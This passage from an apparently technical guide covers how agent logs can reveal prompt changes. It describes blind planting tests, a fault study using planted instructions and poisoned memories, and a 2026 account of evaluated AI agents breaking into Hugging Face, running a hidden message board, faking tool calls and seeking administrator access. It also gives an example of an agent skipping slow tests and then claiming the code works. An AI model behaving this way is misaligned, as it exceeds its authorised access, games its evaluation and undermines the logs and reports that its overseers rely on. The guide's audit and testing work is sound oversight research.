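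Some changes to an agent's prompt seem to fit that wording. If compaction removes a hiring agent's instruction not to consider applicants' ages, the loss could create a risk of discrimination, so there is a strong argument that the log should make that loss identifiable. The argument is weaker for a note about where the agent saved a file. If the provider planned for the agent to write such notes and assessed that feature, the note probably isn't a substantial modification either.

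Article 12 also does not specify how to protect the log. Connecting Software, a software vendor, argues in *When AI Agents Act, Evidence Matters* that a log an administrator can quietly edit would satisfy the article's wording. Bindschaedler and colleagues likewise find that the article does not require cryptographic protection.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), an early draft of a possible standard, proposes a JSON format with a hash chain and optional signatures, written with the Act's logging duty in mind. Sharif submitted the draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and revised it in August 2026. Its required fields cover the agent's identity, the type of action, the outcome and the level of trust. A company that follows the format might still need to add its own fields for what changed in the prompt.

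## Test whether the record reveals a change

A signed log of the 60-call session could pass every integrity check and still leave call 44 unexplained, because the harness never recorded the relevant fact. A team can find such a gap before an incident by making known changes and asking someone else to work out the details from the record.

### Run the test blind

The test needs two people: a planter, who makes the changes, and a reader, who reconstructs the sessions. The reader must not know what the planter changed, because someone who knows that a session contains a poisoned memory will look for one and notice clues they would otherwise overlook.

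1. The planter lists every type of change that the harness permits, and counts each route (file tool, shell command, script) as its own type. The list includes rules lost in compaction, incomplete rollbacks and text copied from outside content.
2. For each session, the planter picks a type and a call at random and makes the change in a test environment. An answer key holds the old and new text, the writer, the source and the call at which the change took effect. The reader gets a hash of the key before starting, so nobody can adjust the answers later.
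3. The planter confirms from a separate source, such as a gateway log, that the changed text reached the model. If an edit to an instruction file never loaded, the key should list it as a write without a load.
4. The planter adds clean sessions with the same tasks. These need events that resemble faults, such as a compaction that keeps every user rule, an edit that the user approved, or a rollback that works. A session in which nothing happens is too easy.
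5. The reader receives the records in random order, without being told how many sessions are clean. For each session, the reader describes the changes, reports that there were none, or states that the record can't settle the matter.
6. The planter scores the answers by rules that both agreed on beforehand.

In a few sessions, the planter should also switch off one logging function. A good reader will report the gap in the record rather than guess what is missing.

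| Score | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Changes found | Planted changes that the reader reported ÷ all planted changes |
| False alarms | Clean sessions where the reader reported a change that didn't happen ÷ all clean sessions |
| Correct origin | Changes with the right writer and source ÷ all planted changes |
| Correct call | Changes placed at the right call ÷ all planted changes |

The origin and call scores both use all planted changes as the denominator. Otherwise, a reader who found 30 of 60 planted changes and traced all 30 correctly would score 100% for origin, despite having traced only half the changes.

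### How many sessions are enough

Suppose the reader finds all 60 of 60 planted changes. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of a perfect score is (1 − *p*)^60. The highest miss rate that still gives a perfect score 5% of the time is:

(1 − *p*)^60 = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9%

At 95% confidence, then, a perfect score on the 60 changes is compatible with a record that hides up to one change in 20. Dividing 3 by the number of changes gives nearly the same limit. If the reader misses two of the 60, the limit rises to about 10%. Lowering it to 1% takes 299 changes without a miss.

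The upper limit on the miss rate is much higher for each type of change. If the 60 changes cover ten types, each type gets six trials, and even if the record reveals all six changes, the miss rate for that type could still be as high as 39%. Having few trials matters less when the record fails completely, because the first trial will probably reveal a problem such as a harness with no logging code for merged memories. Most of the trials should go to changes that the record may reveal only some of the time, such as a summary rewording a rule.

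The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real sessions. A team learns little more from sixty copies of one edit in one task than from a single copy.

The test needs a similar number of clean sessions, because most production sessions are clean. If the reader raises no false alarms in 60 clean sessions, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 4.9%. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 production sessions contain a harmful change and the reader finds all 100. At a 4.9% false-alarm rate, the other 9,900 sessions would produce 485 false alerts, so only about one alert in six would be real. With no false alarms in 299 clean sessions, the rate could be at most 1%, and at that rate about half the alerts would be real.

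### A test with 240 runs

Shah and Kathrotia tested their transfer record on 240 runs, using software to look for the faults. Half the runs had no fault, but they included approved privileged actions, compactions, merged memories, delegated tasks and clean rollbacks. The other 120 had 20 runs from each of six fault families:

- planted instructions that come with a false claim about their source
- user rules that disappear in compaction, some along with an identifier and some through rewording
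- merged memories with more authority than their source
- approvals that the agent uses again after a rollback
- rollbacks that leave old results in the server's cache
- sub-agents that exceed their permissions or pass on untrusted content

The table gives the results, with the number of runs calculated from the percentages. "Correct step" means the software identified the exact step where the fault began.

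| Record | Faults found | False alarms | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry-style spans | 23.3% (28) | 35.0% (42) | 10.8% (13) |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% (20) | 0% | 16.7% (20) |
| Transfer record, checks by code only | 91.7% (110) | 0% | 91.7% (110) |
| Full transfer record | 98.3% (118) | 0% | 98.3% (118) |
| Full record without the sources of segments | Not reported | Not reported | 48.3% (58) |
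| Full record without approvals and cache identifiers | Not reported | Not reported | 65.0% (78) |
| Full record without before-and-after comparisons | Not reported | Not reported | 83.3% (100) |

The spans lacked lasting records of approvals, so the software flagged privileged actions that a user had approved. It also missed false source claims and rewritten history. The tool log caused no false alarms, but it missed reused approvals, stale caches and untrusted text that had passed through memory.

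The full record added little delay. Across 20,000 logged transfers, the median time for each kind of transfer except compaction was between 12.5 and 22.1 microseconds, and 99% of compactions took no more than about 150 microseconds. These times exclude the model checks. The average record took up 524 bytes.

Shah and Kathrotia designed the faults, the competing logs and the winning record, and the last three rows suggest that each family of faults tests one group of fields. Removing the sources loses 60 correct steps, which is the size of three families. Removing approvals and cache identifiers loses 40, the size of two families, and removing the comparisons loses 18, the size of the compaction family minus its two misses. Together, the losses equal all 118 steps that the full record got right. The experiment confirms that those fields are needed for those faults, but a real incident may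 depend on a field that nobody thought to include.

The 35% false-alarm rate depends on the detection software as well as the spans. Software that ignored missing approvals would have raised fewer alarms. Still, other researchers, whom Shah and Kathrotia cite, found some evidence of the same general problem. When they replayed existing agent logs through a monitor, it flagged 29.3% of harmless runs because the logs lacked approvals and timestamps.

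All six families involve transfers that the test harness was built to log, and none involves a script that edits an instruction file without logging the change. The paper also leaves live model workloads in production and agents that work from screenshots for later tests. If a commercial provider hid its cache and the harness missed every incomplete rollback, the full record would reveal at most 98 of the 120 faults, or 82%.

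The statistics above would put the true miss rate below about 5.2% and the false-alarm rate below 2.5%, but only for runs like these. The test gives good reason to think that spans and tool logs omit information needed to investigate such faults. It can't predict how many changes the full record would reveal in production.

### Finding the failure in an ordinary trace

Researchers have separately studied how to find the cause of a failure from an agent's trace. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs from multi-agent systems, each labeled with the agent responsible and the step with the decisive error. According to Shah and Kathrotia, the best of the three original methods identified the exact step in only 14.2% of cases.

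Giving a model the whole log at once worked best for identifying the agent, while going through the log one step at a time worked better for identifying the step. The benchmark's paper attributes this to models' difficulty retrieving details from long text. Identifying the step is also harder than identifying the agent. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that one agent can act many times in a run, so a guess can be right about the agent but wrong about the step.

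The same approach gives better results today. In *DeFA* (2026), reading one step at a time finds the exact step in 22.3% to 27.2% of cases, depending on the model. DeFA's own method works backwards from the failure through a graph of dependencies between events. Shah and Kathrotia report that it was the most accurate method in that comparison at identifying both the agent and the step. The method has to infer the dependencies from the trace, but a record with source fields would supply some of them directly.

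These percentages aren't comparable with the 98.3% because they measure something different. Who&When asks which of an agent's decisions caused the task to fail, and people can reasonably disagree about that. Shah and Kathrotia asked which transfer contained a fault they had inserted, and they gave the software a record made for finding it.

Some of this research also allows near misses. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) accepts an answer within a fixed number of steps of the correct one, and with a margin of three steps, the one-step-at-a-time method in *DeFA* scores around 60%. Such a margin could mislead a team testing a record of prompt changes. If the compaction happened at call 31, an answer of call 28 would count as correct, even though the prompt at call 28 still contained the billing rule.

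A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, is closer to the blind test. Its makers added a known error to a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed, which gave them 12,326 failed runs with known causes (*ReCast*, 2026). A team can plant errors in its own sessions the same way, but it should also keep the runs that still succeed, because a lost rule often does no immediate harm, as in the email experiment by Wang and colleagues.

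*ReCast* also puts all runs of the same task in either the training data or the test data, never both. A team that tunes its alerts on planted sessions needs the same precaution, or it may instead test whether the alerts recognise a familiar task.

Failures without an error message are especially hard to trace. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of faulty security patches that had passed their tests. The mistake rarely began at the edit, and the judges agreed least about where it began when the trace contained only the final file. This is a good reason to store every version of a plan or an instruction file.

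### Reconstruct the 60-call session

The table follows the example session through the full record. The last column shows what happens if the harness leaves that record out.

| Calls | Record | What a reader can establish | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rule R1, linked to the developer's message | The developer banned changes to the billing table | The reader has to find the ban in the transcript, if anyone kept it |
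| 12 | Write record W7, with both texts, the writer and the command | The agent added "skip the slow tests" through the shell | Without the text, the edit could be anything; without the writer, it could be the developer's |
| 12 | W7's source field: no match, three untrusted segments | The wording may be the agent's own or a paraphrase of something it read | The reader may assume that the agent thought of it unprompted |
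| 13 | Load record L13 | The line becomes a standing instruction here | The reader can't date the change from the edit, since some harnesses would load it only at call 31 |
| 14–30 | The list of segments at every call | No other instruction changed | An edit that the agent later reversed could go unnoticed |
| 31 | Compaction record C1, with the old text in the store | The summary dropped R1 | The reader has to compare two long prompts, or can't date the loss at all |
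| 32–43 | The list of segments at every call | Nobody restored the rule | The developer might have repeated it |
| 43 | Plan P4, linked to tool result 42-1 | The agent planned the billing change after an error about a missing column | The new step appears without a visible cause |
| 44 | The list of segments, and the action record with any approval | The prompt contained no ban; the record shows whether anyone approved the command | The reader may conclude that the agent ignored the ban, or that the developer had lifted it |
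| 60 | The tool log and the final message | Whether any slow test ran after call 12 | The reader may accept the claim that the code works |

Most of these gaps would leave a question open. The gap at call 44 is worse because it leads to a wrong answer.

A reader who stops at the first suspicious change could also wrongly attribute the incident to the edit at call 12. The agent made that edit, and it is the most conspicuous change in the session, but nothing in the record connects it to the billing table. Scoring should therefore cover whether readers can identify which change contributed to the outcome, as well as which changes occurred.

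The edit is relevant to the message at call 60. If the tool log contains no slow test after call 12, only the fast tests support the claim that the checkout code works.

Even with every field in place, the reader can't tell where the advice at call 12 came from. The record alone also can't establish whether the agent would have obeyed the billing rule if the rule had been kept, but rerunning call 43 would test this.

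### The records from the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three organisations then tried to reconstruct what the agents had done, and each had different records.

Hugging Face had the agents' actions but not their prompts or reasoning. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a log of more than 17,000 events and says the company didn't yet know which model was behind them. Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions. The company had recovered some of the agent's logs from an outside machine and matched them with its own platform's logs.

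OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, including their reasoning, and alerts from its own systems. It invited in researchers from Redwood Research and from METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of an unsanctioned message board, where about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

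| Investigator | Records available | What was missing | What stayed unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Part of the agent's action log; its own platform logs | Prompts, reasoning and the rest of the action log | At first, which model was involved; the agents' purpose, which it had to infer |
| OpenAI | Transcripts with reasoning; internal alerts and system records | Hugging Face's records, until the companies compared findings | Until 20 July, that its agents were probably responsible |
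| METR | About 1,300 transcripts with reasoning; the message board | The time of each action; some activity and messages | Whether agents had deleted messages or altered transcripts without leaving a trace |

Neither company could identify the incident from its own records alone. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had left behind. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and during its investigation it had also found one of OpenAI's server names and the same outside account. These shared identifiers connected the two sets of logs.

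OpenAI had earlier warnings. An alert on 27 June led responders to an evaluation whose agents were using an improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't recognize the significance of the messages at the time. A blind test wouldn't catch this kind of failure, because it gives the record to someone whose job is to read it.

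The investigators also disagreed about the agents' purpose. Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they were trying to steal the solutions to their test, and OpenAI's account is similar. METR, which had access to the agents' reasoning, concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. OpenAI had access to that reasoning too, so access alone doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

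METR tested its records much as this section recommends. It began with selected transcripts, about 285 by its second visit, and tried to trace a random sample of board messages to the agents that wrote them. The results suggested that the transcripts were missing most of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the analysis on a larger sample, estimated coverage at roughly 30%, and supplied a wider set of transcripts.

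METR used about 1,300 transcripts to try to trace another 100 messages. It found the exact action behind 93, found only the likely agent for six, and couldn't trace the last one. METR concluded that the agents in its set produced "well over 95%" of the board's activity. By the calculation above, one failure in 100 is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 4.7%, so the sample alone supports "over 95%" but not much more.

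The sample can't reveal activity that never reached the board. Agents also passed messages through other channels, though METR thinks only a small minority of messages went that way. Some transcripts were missing activity because the agent's container had reset or the transcript ended early.

The harness did not record a time with each action in the transcripts, so METR had to estimate the times from moments when an agent had read a clock or got the time from a web server. When METR tested the method on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes. The worst estimate was about nine hours off. The known times tended to cluster together, so the typical error elsewhere is probably larger.

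When an agent read a message from another agent, outside content entered its prompt and could steer it. To follow a plan from one agent to another, METR also had to work out who had written each message and who had read it, which a write record and a load record would have shown.

The reports also differ on tampering. METR estimates that about 7% of its transcripts contained tool calls that the agents had successfully faked, although all the cases it found were small experiments. OpenAI says none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two statements may refer to different logs. An intact log can still contain a false tool result if the result was already false when the harness received it, so investigators also need the operating system's record of which commands ran.

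METR's first search for deception missed the faked tool calls. Researchers noticed some during follow-up work, and a new search for transcript tampering then turned up at least 96 cases. AI agents did most of the reading, and METR describes them as often unreliable. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A team that uses a model as the reader in a blind test should have people check a sample of the model's answers, including some for sessions it reported as clean.

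OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted it. METR saw agents try to delete or edit messages but found no successful attempt, and it had no transcripts from that later period. METR considers significant changes to the board unlikely but can't rule them out.
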